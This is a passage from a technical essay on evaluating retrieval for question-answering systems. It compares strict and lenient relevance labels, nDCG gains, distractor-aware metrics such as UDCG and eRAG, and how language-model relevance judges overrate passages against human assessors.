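Both systems have an answer at rank 4, and both scores are divided by the score of the same best list, so only ranks 1 to 3 affect which system scores higher. X has three related chunks there, worth 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13. Y has an answer at rank 1, worth whatever gain an answer is given. Y therefore wins whenever that gain is above 2.13. An evaluator who sets the gain at 2 for an answer and 1 for a related chunk has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that three related chunks at the top of the list can outweigh one answer.

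Both pairs of gains come from standard formulas. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, using the grade itself as the gain produces 2 and 1, while the formula Hattori used, 2^grade − 1, produces 3 and 1. On TREC's four-point scale, a perfect answer is worth three related passages under the first formula and seven under the second. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) describes a similar choice in a method that scores a document by the separate pieces of information it supports. One version gives half credit for partial support, and a stricter version credits only full support.

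The discount also affects how many related chunks it takes to match one answer. To judge the deeper parts of a ranking, Craswell and colleagues used NCG, a version of nDCG that drops the discount and adds up the gains in the top k. With gains of 3 and 1, X and Y would tie at 6 points each under NCG, because three related chunks count as much as one answer wherever they appear in the top k.

nDCG is strict when a related chunk has a gain of zero, and lenient when it has the same gain as a chunk that contains the answer. With strict scoring, X scores 0.26 and Y scores 0.88. With lenient scoring, X scores 0.87 and Y scores 0.49. For a question with one short answer, like the notice period, a gain of zero is the easiest to defend, because chunks about delivery won't tell the tenant how many days to allow. When related chunks do have some value, the evaluator can try two or three different gains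 for them. If the better retriever changes with the gain, the evaluator can't choose between the retrievers using nDCG alone.

### What related passages do to the denominator

In the example, lenient scoring tripled the number of chunks counted as correct. TREC's label counts show how large the effect is in a real test. *TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) lists the counts for the 2019 and 2020 passage tasks, and *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* adds those for 2021.

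| Year | Grade 0 | Grade 1 (related) | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Correct, strict | Correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,158 | 1,601 | 1,804 | 697 | 2,501 | 4,102 |
| 2020 | 7,780 | 1,940 | 1,020 | 646 | 1,666 | 3,606 |
| 2021 | 4,338 | 3,063 | 2,341 | 1,086 | 3,427 | 6,490 |

(Dewan and colleagues print 5,168 for grade 0 in 2019, but the official total of 9,260 judgments leaves room for only 5,158.)

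Counting related passages as correct enlarges the denominator of recall by 64% in 2019, 116% in 2020 and 89% in 2021. With all the questions pooled, a retriever that returned every answer-bearing passage in the 2020 judgments and nothing else would have a lenient recall of 46%. A retriever that returned every related passage and no answer-bearing ones would score higher, at 54%. In 2019 the same two retrievers would score 61% and 39%, so their order under lenient scoring can depend on how many related passages the assessors found.

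Averages also hide large differences between questions. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* reports that the number of answer-bearing passages in the 2019 passage test ranged from 3 to 219 per question. A perfect list of ten would have a strict recall of 100% for a question with 3 such passages and under 5% for the one with 219. On a collection like this, recall at a small k mostly reflects how many passages contain the answer. A company's own collection is more likely to have one or two answers per question, so the number of related chunks matters more there.

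TREC's rule for binary metrics is strict. *TREC 2019*, NIST's download page for the judgments, says that "Related" (grade 1) is "actually NOT Relevant". Anyone computing binary metrics with trec_eval, NIST's scoring program, must therefore either raise the cut-off to grade 2 with the option -l 2 or change every 1 in the file to 0. An evaluator who forgets gets lenient scores, and readers can't tell this from the published number. NIST's *2020 Deep Learning Track* (2020) repeats the warning, and its *2021 Deep Learning Track* (2022) supplies a second file in which the 1s are already 0.

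nDCG needs the original grades, so that second file is unsuitable for it. TREC's nDCG gives a related passage a gain of 1, while the binary metrics give it no credit. A single row of TREC results can therefore contain a strict reciprocal rank beside an nDCG that includes partial credit for related passages. Hattori's results also include strict recall and reciprocal rank beside a graded nDCG. A new retriever that returns more related passages could show a real improvement in nDCG and a real decline in the other metrics.

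The cut-off for whole documents is lower because a grade 1 document does provide some relevant information, though possibly very little. For passages, researchers still follow the strict rule. For example, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats only grades 2 and 3 as relevant when converting the labels to binary.

### Changing the rule on saved results

The example with X and Y was built to make the winner change, but *Same Ranking, Different Winner* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports similar reversals in tests of assistants that remember past conversations. These assistants often store both a user's message and notes that software has extracted from it. Suppose a user wrote, "The train to work takes 45 minutes, so I get through a lot of novels." The store might contain that message, a note that the commute takes 45 minutes, and a note that the user likes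 novels. If the user later asks how long the commute is, the test's answer key typically points to the original message, and the evaluator has to decide whether the notes count too.

Panthi and Abdelfattah compared three rules. "Raw" credits only the original message, "Source" credits the message and every note made from it, and "Canonical" credits only the notes, which such a system is meant to give its reader. Unlike strict and lenient labels, these rules go by where a stored item came from, not what it contains. But Source and Canonical have the same weakness as lenient scoring, because both would credit the note about novels, which comes from the right message but doesn't answer the question.

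Panthi and Abdelfattah ran four retrievers on two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, and saved the top 60 results for each question. They scored these same lists under each rule, so any difference in the scores had to come from the rule. They compared rules only on questions where there was something to credit under each rule. Switching from Raw to Canonical changed nDCG for 83% to 94% of these questions, depending on the retriever and benchmark.

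They repeated the scoring with two existing memory systems, Mem0 and MemoryOS. These are the nDCG@60 scores:

| Benchmark | System | Raw | Source | Canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Mem0 | 0.275 | 0.663 | 0.617 |
| LoCoMo | MemoryOS | 0.434 | 0.579 | 0.409 |
| LongMemEval-S | Mem0 | 0.567 | 0.717 | 0.435 |
| LongMemEval-S | MemoryOS | 0.231 | 0.812 | 0.730 |

On LoCoMo, MemoryOS beats Mem0 under Raw and loses to it under the other two rules. On LongMemEval-S, the ranking flips in the opposite direction. A broader rule raises some systems' scores more than others, so subtracting a constant afterwards can't correct for it.

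The choice of score also changed a design decision. Panthi and Abdelfattah limited the software to extracting one, five or eight notes from each message. For keyword search, Raw and Canonical scores were better with a limit of one than with a limit of five, but Source scores were better with five. Source scores were better with the larger limit in all six comparisons they made. A developer who looked only at Source scores would extract and store more notes, while one who looked at Raw scores would usually keep the smaller store.

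To check whether the extra credit was deserved, they took all 1,902 cases in which Raw recorded a miss and the other two rules recorded a hit. Five language models judged whether the credited note supported the answer, and the majority decided. For the 1,876 cases with a valid label from every model, the results were:

| Label | Share of cases | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | 29.2% | The note fully supports the answer |
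| Partial | 39.6% | The note has related evidence but needs more context |
| Does not support | 31.2% | The note contradicts, omits or has nothing to do with the evidence |

Of the extra hits, 29% contained the full answer (33% on LoCoMo and 21% on LongMemEval-S). Strict scoring could keep somewhat more than that, because some of the partial notes might count as answer-bearing if the definition accepts notes that explicitly state the main part of the answer. It would still reject most of the notes that miss the answer entirely and any that supply only background.

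The raters agreed fairly well. Before the full audit, a person and four of the models labelled the same 115 cases. Each model gave the same three-way label as the person in 82% to 89% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79 for the five raters. In the full audit, two models gave the same three-way label in 85.9% of cases on average. Merging "partial" with "supports" raised this to 90.9%.

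The merged figure measures agreement under lenient labels, where partial support counts. Strict labels require a different figure, which is how often the two models agreed on whether support was full. Panthi and Abdelfattah don't report it, but their two averages imply that it is between 85.9% and 95.0%, because in 5% of cases the models differed only over whether support was full or partial. The check against human labels is also small, with one main annotator and a second person who labeled 36 of the cases.

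Comparing answer quality did not identify a best rule either. On LoCoMo, the average word overlap with the reference answer was 0.123 when the retrieved list contained the original message but not the notes, and 0.046 when it contained the notes but not the message. On LongMemEval-S the order was reversed, at 0.030 and 0.065, though only 32 cases had the message without the notes. Panthi and Abdelfattah recommend choosing the rule based on what the finished system will provide. For a system that provides notes, they recommend Canonical, with Raw reported beside it. For one whose users read the original messages, they recommend Raw. They treat Source as a stress test because much of the extra credit it gave was undeserved.

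### When related passages should count

Lenient scoring suits tasks in which a person or model will read widely and a chunk can help without answering anything by itself. *NeuCLIRTech* (2026) describes a test of search over scientific abstracts in Chinese. Its assessors imagined writing a paper's background section and judged whether they would want to read each result and possibly cite it. No single abstract can meet that need, so a search that returned only the most central paper would not give the writer enough. Lenient scoring also suits searches by people who are exploring an unfamiliar subject and don't yet have a precise question.

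Some precise questions also need background. If a tenant asks whether a particular letter counts as valid notice, the answer may require both the clause on delivery and the definition of "building manager", even if neither is enough by itself. For such questions, the agency can use an intermediate rule that counts a related chunk only if the labeller has marked it as necessary for the answer. This credits the definition without crediting every reminder letter that mentions notice.

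Reporting lenient scores beside strict ones also helps with diagnosis. High lenient recall with low strict recall suggests a problem with the reranker or the way the documents are split, while low recall on both suggests that the search is missing the topic. Strict scores should still be the main result for a system that answers specific questions from a fixed list of chunks. However, strict scores still count a related chunk without the answer as harmless, while some newer metrics subtract points for these distractors.

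### What to report

A report should give each binary metric at both the strict and lenient relevance cut-offs, define every grade, and state the gains used for nDCG. It should not replace the strict and lenient scores with their average. Panthi and Abdelfattah tried three ways of combining scores from their single rules, and each ranked the retrievers in the same order as one of those rules, so combining the scores amounted to choosing one rule without disclosing it. They also examined 11 papers on conversational memory and found that none specified which stored forms of a message earned credit.

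A report should give the value of k with every score. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's results for LoCoMo, switching from Raw to Source raised average nDCG by 57% at k = 60 and by 84% at k = 20. If the systems use chunks of different lengths, the report should also give scores for a fixed number of tokens, because five long chunks give the reader model more text than five short ones.

Kuehlkamp and colleagues show that a token budget can change which kind of chunk scores better. They compared plain chunks with chunks to which a language model had added a description of the surrounding document, typically about 80 tokens long. On a collection of research papers, the descriptions raised nDCG@10 from 0.098 to 0.114, using a version of the metric that credits each stretch of evidence only once. But when the retrieved text, including the descriptions, had to fit into 512 tokens, the plain chunks covered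 more of the evidence (0.052 against 0.046). The same reversal occurred on Wikipedia articles. An evaluator who reported only k = 10 would therefore recommend the descriptions even for a system with a small token budget.

Reported scores should also name the version of the relevance judgments used. NIST later added labels to its 2021 judgments and warns that scores from the original and expanded files are not comparable. This is partly because passages unjudged in one file may be labeled correct in the other.

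Finally, the report needs the strict hit rate, which is the share of questions with at least one answer-bearing chunk in the top k, and the share of questions with at least one such chunk in the gold set. TREC controls the second share when it builds a test. In 2019 its assessors worked on 52 passage questions, and the final set kept only the 43 that had at least three answer-bearing passages and not too high a proportion of relevant ones. A company that samples questions from its users will have some that its documents cannot answer.

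Strict recall is undefined for questions that have no passage labeled relevant under the strict rule, and leaving them out can raise the average score. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests, the questions that every rule could score were easier than the others, with a Raw nDCG 0.086 higher on average. An evaluator comparing strict and lenient scores should therefore use the same questions for both and report how many were excluded.

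Graded nDCG is riskier here because it remains defined even when no chunk contains the answer. Suppose the agency's collection has four related chunks about subletting, but nothing that says whether a tenant may sublet. A retriever that ranks those four chunks first gets an nDCG@5 of 1.00 because that is the best possible ranking, even though the reader can't answer the question from them.

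## Which labels predict whether the answer comes out right

For the tenant's question, strict scoring put System Y ahead and lenient scoring put System X ahead. An evaluator can choose between the two rules by checking which one's scores better predict correct answers. To do this, the evaluator runs the reader model on many retrieved lists, grades its answers, and measures how closely the grades follow each rule's scores. The usual measure is a correlation, which is 1 if grades and scores always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated.

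### Labels for the topic and labels for the answer

Tian and colleagues, who distinguished topical relevance from answer containment, ran this check on the TREC questions of 2019 and 2020. Their reader was Llama-3-8B. They scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the closest passage that TREC's assessors had labelled relevant. The utility of a retrieved list was the relative change from the answer the reader gave with no passages:

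utility = (score with the passages − score without them) ÷ score without them

Relevance clearly helped overall on the 2019 questions, where five relevant passages had an average utility of 0.12, compared with −0.01 for five non-relevant ones. But across individual questions, the correlation between nDCG and utility was small, and it fell as the list grew towards 15 passages, even though average utility kept rising. In these data, relevance looks more like a necessary condition for a useful list than a sufficient one, since some lists with a high nDCG led to poor answers and no list with a low nDCG led to a large gain.

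This result is weak evidence for two reasons. First, answers were marked crudely, by their similarity to the relevant passages, so an answer of "30 days" written in the style of the guidance letter would score almost the same as "60 days". Second, although Tian and colleagues call TREC's labels topical, a passage must contain an answer to get either of the top two grades, so the study can't isolate the effect of related passages.

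Salemi and Zamani (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They labelled the same retrieved passages in several ways and measured how well each set of labels predicted the reader's performance. One rule accepted passages that contained the answer string. Another accepted every passage from a Wikipedia page that the benchmark lists as a source, so it must have accepted many related passages. A third accepted passages that the language model Mistral 7B judged relevant to the question. The table gives the correlation between precision and answer correctness for lists of 50 passages found by keyword search, measured by Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings.

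| A passage counts as correct if | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contains the answer string | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| It comes from a listed source page | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B judged it relevant | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Labels tied to the answer were about twice as good as labels tied to the page at predicting whether the answer came out right. The test favoured them somewhat, because these three benchmarks counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the same answer string. The reader was also tiny by current standards, a version of T5 with 60 million parameters.

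*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found a similar gap using human evaluators' scores. The recall measure it chose for retrieved spans of text correlated with those scores at 0.35, while recall of whole documents correlated at 0.05.

Labels for the separate pieces of information that passages supply can predict answer quality even better. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) scored retrieval this way and concluded that the scores reliably predict output quality when retrieval and writing have the same aim. The link was weaker in systems that search repeatedly or have more complex pipelines.

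Even so, a score based on relevance labels can miss much of what affects the reader's answers. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) fixed a set of five retrieved candidates for each of 2,724 questions and varied only which ones the reader received and in what order. nDCG did not reliably predict answer quality, especially when the reader could receive five passages instead of one, possibly because relevance labels treat all passages without the answer as equal even though some do much more harm than others.

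### How much a passage distracts the reader

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure that harm one passage at a time. They give the reader a question and a single passage that lacks the answer, with an instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain one. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the reader answers anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

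The evaluator can compute this from the probabilities the model assigns to its next token, without generating an answer.

Amiraz and colleagues used a question about which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. One model-written passage reports a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, while another passage describes other Willie Nelson songs in films. Their distracting effects on the small model Falcon-3-3B were 1.00 and 0.34, respectively. When each passage was placed in the prompt after one with the right answer, Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" with the first and "Honeysuckle Rose" with the second. Both are related passages, so strict scoring gives neither any credit and lenient scoring gives them equal credit.

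They repeated this on Natural Questions with seven readers. They called a passage a hard distractor if its effect was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2. Adding one hard distractor to the gold passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the reader. Adding a weak one lowered it by 0.5 to 5 points. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest reader, accuracy was 81.1% with the gold passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 75.2% with a hard one.

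Better retrieval can make this problem worse. Among passages without the answer, those that the retriever ranked higher were more distracting on average, and adding a reranker increased the effect in the top few places. This is probably because a passage that the reranker wrongly ranks highly has a good chance of misleading the reader too. If the letting agency installs a better reranker, the term clause may move up while the chunks around it become more misleading, and strict precision would measure only the first change.

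The measure records only whether the reader answers, so a reader that does not follow its instructions and gives the right answer from memory still counts as distracted. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the scores mainly to rank passages for the same question, since answering from memory should affect all of those passages alike.

### A metric that subtracts for distractors

Two of these researchers, with three other colleagues, then built the distracting effect into a retrieval metric. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, call it Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain, or UDCG. Each passage gets a utility between −1 and 1:

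- If the passage contains the answer, utility = P(the reader answers | question, passage)
- If it does not, utility = −P(the reader answers | question, passage)

A content label sets the sign, and the reader's behaviour sets the size. An answer-bearing passage earns less if its text is so convoluted that the reader often declines to answer from it. The metric combines the utilities of the k passages:

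UDCG = σ((sum of positive utilities + γ × sum of negative utilities) ÷ k)

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which keeps the result between 0 and 1, and γ sets the weight of the distractors. Trappolini and colleagues found that γ = 1/3 worked well across their readers and datasets. At that setting, three passages that are certain to be distractors offset one that is certain to contain the answer.

We can use the formula to score the two lists that ranked differently under strict and lenient labels. Suppose the reminder letter in System X's list says that keys are due back within 14 days, and the reader often mistakes this for the notice period. The probabilities below are invented.

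| Chunk in X's list | P(reader answers) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery clause (R) | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Notice form (R) | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Reminder letter (R) | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Term clause (A) | 0.95 | +0.95 |
| Parking clause (N) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The positive utilities add up to 0.95 and the negative ones to −0.85. UDCG is therefore σ((0.95 − 0.85 ÷ 3) ÷ 5) = σ(0.133) = 0.533. If the two chunks in Y that contain the answer have utilities of 0.95 and 0.90 and the other three have utilities of zero, Y's UDCG is σ(1.85 ÷ 5) = σ(0.37) = 0.591.

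If X returned a harmless reminder letter, with a probability of 0.05, in place of the misleading one, its UDCG would rise to 0.544, but its strict hit, recall, precision and reciprocal rank would stay the same. The differences in UDCG look small because, with γ = 1/3, it can only range from 0.417 to 0.731. For the same reason, a score of 0.533 should not be read as a percentage.

The order of the chunks doesn't affect this version. Trappolini and colleagues also trained a version with separate weights for each position in the list, and it predicted answers hardly any better.

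### How well it predicts answers

Trappolini and colleagues gave six readers one relevant passage surrounded by either four weak distractors or four hard ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the hard distractors than with the weak ones. Older metrics miss this difference, because strict ones give both lists the same score if the relevant passage has the same rank.

For each question, the main test used ten random lists of five passages, drawn from 25 retrieved passages. The reader answered the question from each list. The test then compared each metric's ranking of the ten lists with their ranking by outcome: correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers. It was run with six readers on five sets of questions.

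The UDCG paper reports that its metric improves the correlation by up to 36% over traditional metrics, and it describes that figure as the trained version's average gain over nDCG. The paper's published results imply a smaller average gain. Across the 30 combinations of reader and question set, the mean correlation is 0.543 for nDCG and 0.643 for the trained version, a rise of 0.100, or 18%. The simple version averages 0.640. Plain precision averages 0.578, so about a third of the simple version's gain over nDCG can be achieved just by not discounting by rank.

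Their results for Natural Questions show what each further ingredient adds. These are averages over the six readers:

| Metric | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| nDCG with binary labels | 0.52 |
| Precision | 0.55 |
| UDCG with distractors ignored | 0.58 |
| UDCG | 0.61 |

The third row replaces precision's binary label with the probability that the reader answers from the passage, and the last row adds the penalty for distractors. Each change adds about three points. In the trained version, leaving out distractors lowered the correlation by 3% to 8%, and also using binary labels brought the total drop to as much as 17%.

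The penalty matters more for preventing wrong answers than for producing right ones. In a separate test, Trappolini and colleagues chose the best five of the 25 passages using either binary labels or utilities. Both methods ranked every passage that contained the answer above the rest, so they differed mainly in which other passages they chose. Using utilities raised the share of correct answers by only one or two percentage points. But Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, and the other readers' fell by roughly 40% to 55%, mostly because the models abstained instead. For the agency, this would mean that the assistant tells fewer tenants "14 days" and more often says it doesn't know.

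### Limits of the test

The labels partly defined the outcome in this test. Trappolini and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference and the list held at least one passage labelled relevant. If the list had no such passage, even a right answer did not count as correct. This rule had a good purpose, which was to credit retrieval and not the reader's memory. But it guarantees some correlation between the outcome and any metric that uses the same labels. If the judge overlooked a passage containing the answer, the error would affect both the metric and the outcome.

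This affects the absolute correlations more than the comparison between nDCG and UDCG, because both use the labels. However, Trappolini and colleagues balanced the lists so that half had no relevant passage, and nDCG can't rank those lists because it scores them all zero. UDCG can still rank them because it uses a measure of how readily the reader answers from each passage alone, taken with the same prompt that later produces the final answer. The gain from UDCG might therefore be smaller in a real system with fewer such lists. The balancing can't explain all of the gain, though, because UDCG still beat precision on Natural Questions with its distractor penalty switched off.

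Comparing random lists for one question also differs from an evaluator's usual task of comparing two retrievers over hundreds of questions. A metric that works well on random lists could still add little to strict precision when comparing retrievers. The questions were in English and had short factual answers, and the readers were open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, none newer than early 2025.

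UDCG also needs the reader's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. The agency could instead run the reader several times on each chunk and count how often it answers, but that costs more and gives a rougher estimate. Finally, UDCG assumes that an answer-bearing passage contains nothing misleading. A letter that gives the old 30-day period before announcing the new 60-day one would violate that assumption. The reader might take the wrong number from it, but the passage would still get a positive score.

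### Taking the label from the reader's answer

Salemi and Zamani's own method, eRAG, runs the reader on each retrieved passage separately and scores the answer against the reference. It uses that score as the passage's label instead of a content label. Any standard retrieval metric can then combine the labels. For example, the term clause gets 1 if the reader answers "60 days" from it alone, and the delivery clause gets 0 if the reader answers "in writing" from it.

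In their test, eRAG predicted answer quality better than any of the content labels. With precision as the metric, its correlation was 0.53 on Natural Questions and 0.59 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.35 and 0.40 for labels based on whether a passage contains the answer string. eRAG was also about 2.5 times as fast as running the reader on whole lists of 50 passages, because the computation needed to process a text grows faster than its length. Labels given to one passage at a time can't reflect how the reader combines several, and eRAG's correlation fell as the lists got longer, as Tian and colleagues found for nDCG.

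Trappolini and colleagues got a very different result, with an average correlation of just 0.18 for eRAG, far below that for precision. They suggest that eRAG ignores the damage done by distractors, and that the word-overlap measure they used to score its answers is weak. Their rule for correct answers probably contributed too. If the reader states a fact it learned in training whatever passage it receives, eRAG gives high labels to passages that have nothing to do with the question, but the test doesn't count that answer as correct. When Trappolini and colleagues used eRAG to choose five passages, only 71% to 77% of the lists included a relevant one, although 87% could have.

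An eRAG label records what one reader does with a passage, so if the agency replaces its reader, it has to compute every eRAG label again. Any change in its retrieval scores could then come from the new reader instead of the retriever. The content label on the term clause would remain valid because it records only what is in the passage, and the 60-day figure would still be in the clause.

UDCG also depends to some extent on which model reads the passages. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* had a distracting effect of 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B but only 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B. However, Amiraz and colleagues found that their seven readers ranked passages similarly, so a passage that distracted one was usually among the more distracting ones for another. The ranking may therefore carry over to a new reader even if the size of the effect does not.

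Labels based on the reader's answers also need a reference answer for every question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to using such labels to train retrievers in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*. They add that a retriever trained on these labels for one task does not transfer well to another task, or even to another way of scoring the same task. This is a reason for evaluators to keep content labels as the permanent record and to treat eRAG or UDCG as a measurement of one particular system.

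### Distractors and newer readers

The harm from passages that are on the topic but lack the answer may be shrinking. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent models on 270 questions about long PDF files. They put the document with the answer among others of 10 to 40 pages each. Some of these were on the same topic, and a model, a text-matching check and a person had screened them for the answer. The rest came from other questions and were about as long, so length alone could not explain a difference.

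| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| With four from other questions | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| With four on the same topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Four documents on the same topic lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 4 points more than the other documents did, and the difference was 3 points with two documents. Luo and colleagues found the pooled difference statistically significant. For gemini-3.5-flash, being on the same topic had no consistent effect.

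This is encouraging, but it does not show that newer readers are robust to hard distractors. Luo and colleagues chose documents by topic and did not measure how distracting they were. Most may have been weak distractors, which lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by only a point in the earlier experiment.

Passages that offer a wrong answer are still a serious problem. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a model write a misleading passage for each question and tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the MultihopRAG questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84 without distractors, 81 with a random document and 33 with the misleading passage. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77 to 72 with the misleading passage. On another set, SealQA, gpt-oss-120b lost 23 points and Gemini lost fewer than two. A model that scores well without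 distractors, or resists them on one dataset, may still be misled on another. Accuracy also tended to fall when the models reasoned for longer about noisy inputs.

*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which the kind of distractor made a large difference to accuracy. For each of 500 questions, the evidence was shuffled with five other passages, and Mistral 7B received the first five of the set. It answered 71.4% of the questions correctly when the other passages came from other questions, but only 41.6% when a model had written them to support a plausible wrong answer. Having Mistral 7B rate each passage's relevance from 0 to 5, and keeping the top five, raised these figures to 78.2% and 47.8%, but the gap between them stayed at about 30 points.

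Distractors also reduce the accuracy of recent models. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, all with high reasoning effort, on questions whose answers change over time. The distractors included outdated and fabricated documents. Reranking, filtering and organising the evidence all failed to restore the accuracy the models had with only the correct evidence. Tests with outdated documents alone underestimated the difficulty.

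In a very long prompt, a small share of distractors can cause most of the loss in accuracy. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, filled prompts of 128,000 tokens with a gold passage and varying shares of related and unrelated text. In one setting, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total accuracy loss had occurred by the time related passages made up 10% of the filler. They attribute this to the model having a fixed amount of attention to divide among tokens. They estimate that in Llama-3.1-8B, a token from a related passage received about 340 times as much attention as one from simple filler sentences, so related passages making up a tenth of the filler could receive 97% of the attention that went to filler.

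Removing some related passages helped mainly by shortening the prompt. The choice of passages to remove made a clear difference only when almost no related ones remained. UDCG subtracts the same amount for the tenth distractor as for the first, so it would probably describe such prompts badly. It is less clear that this matters for a list of five or ten short chunks.

### What to add to the labels

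An evaluator can record much of this without running a reader. The agency already labels each chunk as answer-bearing, related or irrelevant, and notes any wrong answer in an outdated letter. It could extend that note to every chunk that mentions a plausible wrong answer and report, alongside strict precision, how many of these chunks reach the top k. The chunk giving 14 days for returning keys would get this label, but the delivery clause would not. The label should apply even when a passage rejects the wrong answer, because the passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* called the belief a misconception and still misled the reader. Unlike a distracting effect, the label would remain valid if the reader changed, but Trappolini and colleagues did not test how well such labels predict whether answers are right.

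The agency can test that itself on a sample of tenants' questions. It should use the lists that its candidate retrievers return, and mark each answer against the reference without looking at the chunk labels, so that the labels don't influence the marking. It should record wrong answers and refusals separately, since distractors affect the balance between them. If strict precision already predicts which retriever gives tenants more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, the agency has little reason to compute UDCG. If two retrievers have equal strict scores but one leads to more wrong answers, the agency should first compare how many chunks containing wrong answers each one returns.

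## How language models mislabel related passages

Strict scoring depends on telling chunks that contain the answer from chunks that are only on the topic. If the letting agency takes the top ten chunks from three retrievers for 500 questions, it may have to make up to 15,000 of these decisions. A language model can make them cheaply. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues report in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs between $0.53 and $2.31 per thousand labels when it grades passages in batches, so the whole job would cost less than $35. But some of the labels will be wrong, and most of the judges that researchers have tested grade passages higher than people do.

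### What goes into a judge's prompt

A language model judge usually grades one question and passage at a time. Software puts each pair into a template and sends it to the model as a separate request, so earlier passages can't influence the grade, though they sometimes influence a human assessor's. The template also defines the grades and may include a reference answer or a few passages that people have already labelled.

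Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues compared three prompts in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024). The simplest contains TREC's definitions of grades 0 to 3, the query, the passage, and an instruction to reply only with a number. Another asks for an explanation before the grade. The third adapts a prompt that Microsoft researchers developed for Bing. Upadhyay and colleagues released UMBRELA, an open reproduction of Bing's method, in 2024, and it became the standard judge in this research.

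The adapted Bing prompt starts with the same four definitions, followed by instructions for the model to imagine writing a report on the subject, consider what the searcher probably wants, rate how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy it is, and give an overall score. The prompt also reserves the higher scores for a page that is "primarily about the topic, or contains vital information about the topic", which conflicts with the definitions. The delivery clause in the lease is primarily about notice, so a model could follow this instruction and give it a 2, although under the definitions a passage without an answer gets at most a 1.

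Four of the five large models for which Alaofi and colleagues give full results labelled more passages relevant with this prompt than with the plain one. The share GPT-4o labelled relevant rose from 32% to 41%, compared with 33% for human assessors. The prompts differ in several ways, so the instruction about topic may not be the cause. Asking GPT-4 for an explanation lowered its share from 53% to 31%.

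UMBRELA was still in use in late 2026, when Agichtein and colleagues gave it to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 with two additions. The first was the share of passages that assessors typically put in each grade, which shows the model how rare the high grades are. The second was a set of example passages with their NIST grades, with one passage per grade from each of three other questions.

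Some newer judges write no text. Jev, which TypeSafe AI presented in September 2026, chooses among fixed options and returns a probability with its choice. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, gave Jev a query and a document and asked it to pick a grade, with the grades worded as in each test collection.

Even the role that the prompt assigns can change the labels. Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, asked six models to judge in roles such as domain expert or evidence checker. Most labels stayed close to those from plain UMBRELA, but the judges became somewhat stricter or more lenient. Evaluators should therefore publish the prompt as well as the model's name.

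### Four small models against NIST's assessors

Yu and colleagues studied overrating, in which a model gives a passage a higher label than a human assessor did. They ran four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the TREC passage tests of 2019 and 2020, with variations of the UMBRELA prompt, and compared the labels with NIST's. The first figure in each cell below is for 2019 and the second is for 2020. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to the label it gave, averaged over the passages it placed in the two answer grades.

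| Judge | Labels too high | Labels too low | Average error, in grades | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62%, 67% | 8%, 5% | +0.74, +0.90 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50%, 51% | 12%, 8% | +0.56, +0.69 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 54%, 55% | 10%, 7% | +0.56, +0.65 | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47%, 45% | 10%, 7% | +0.46, +0.52 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.97 |

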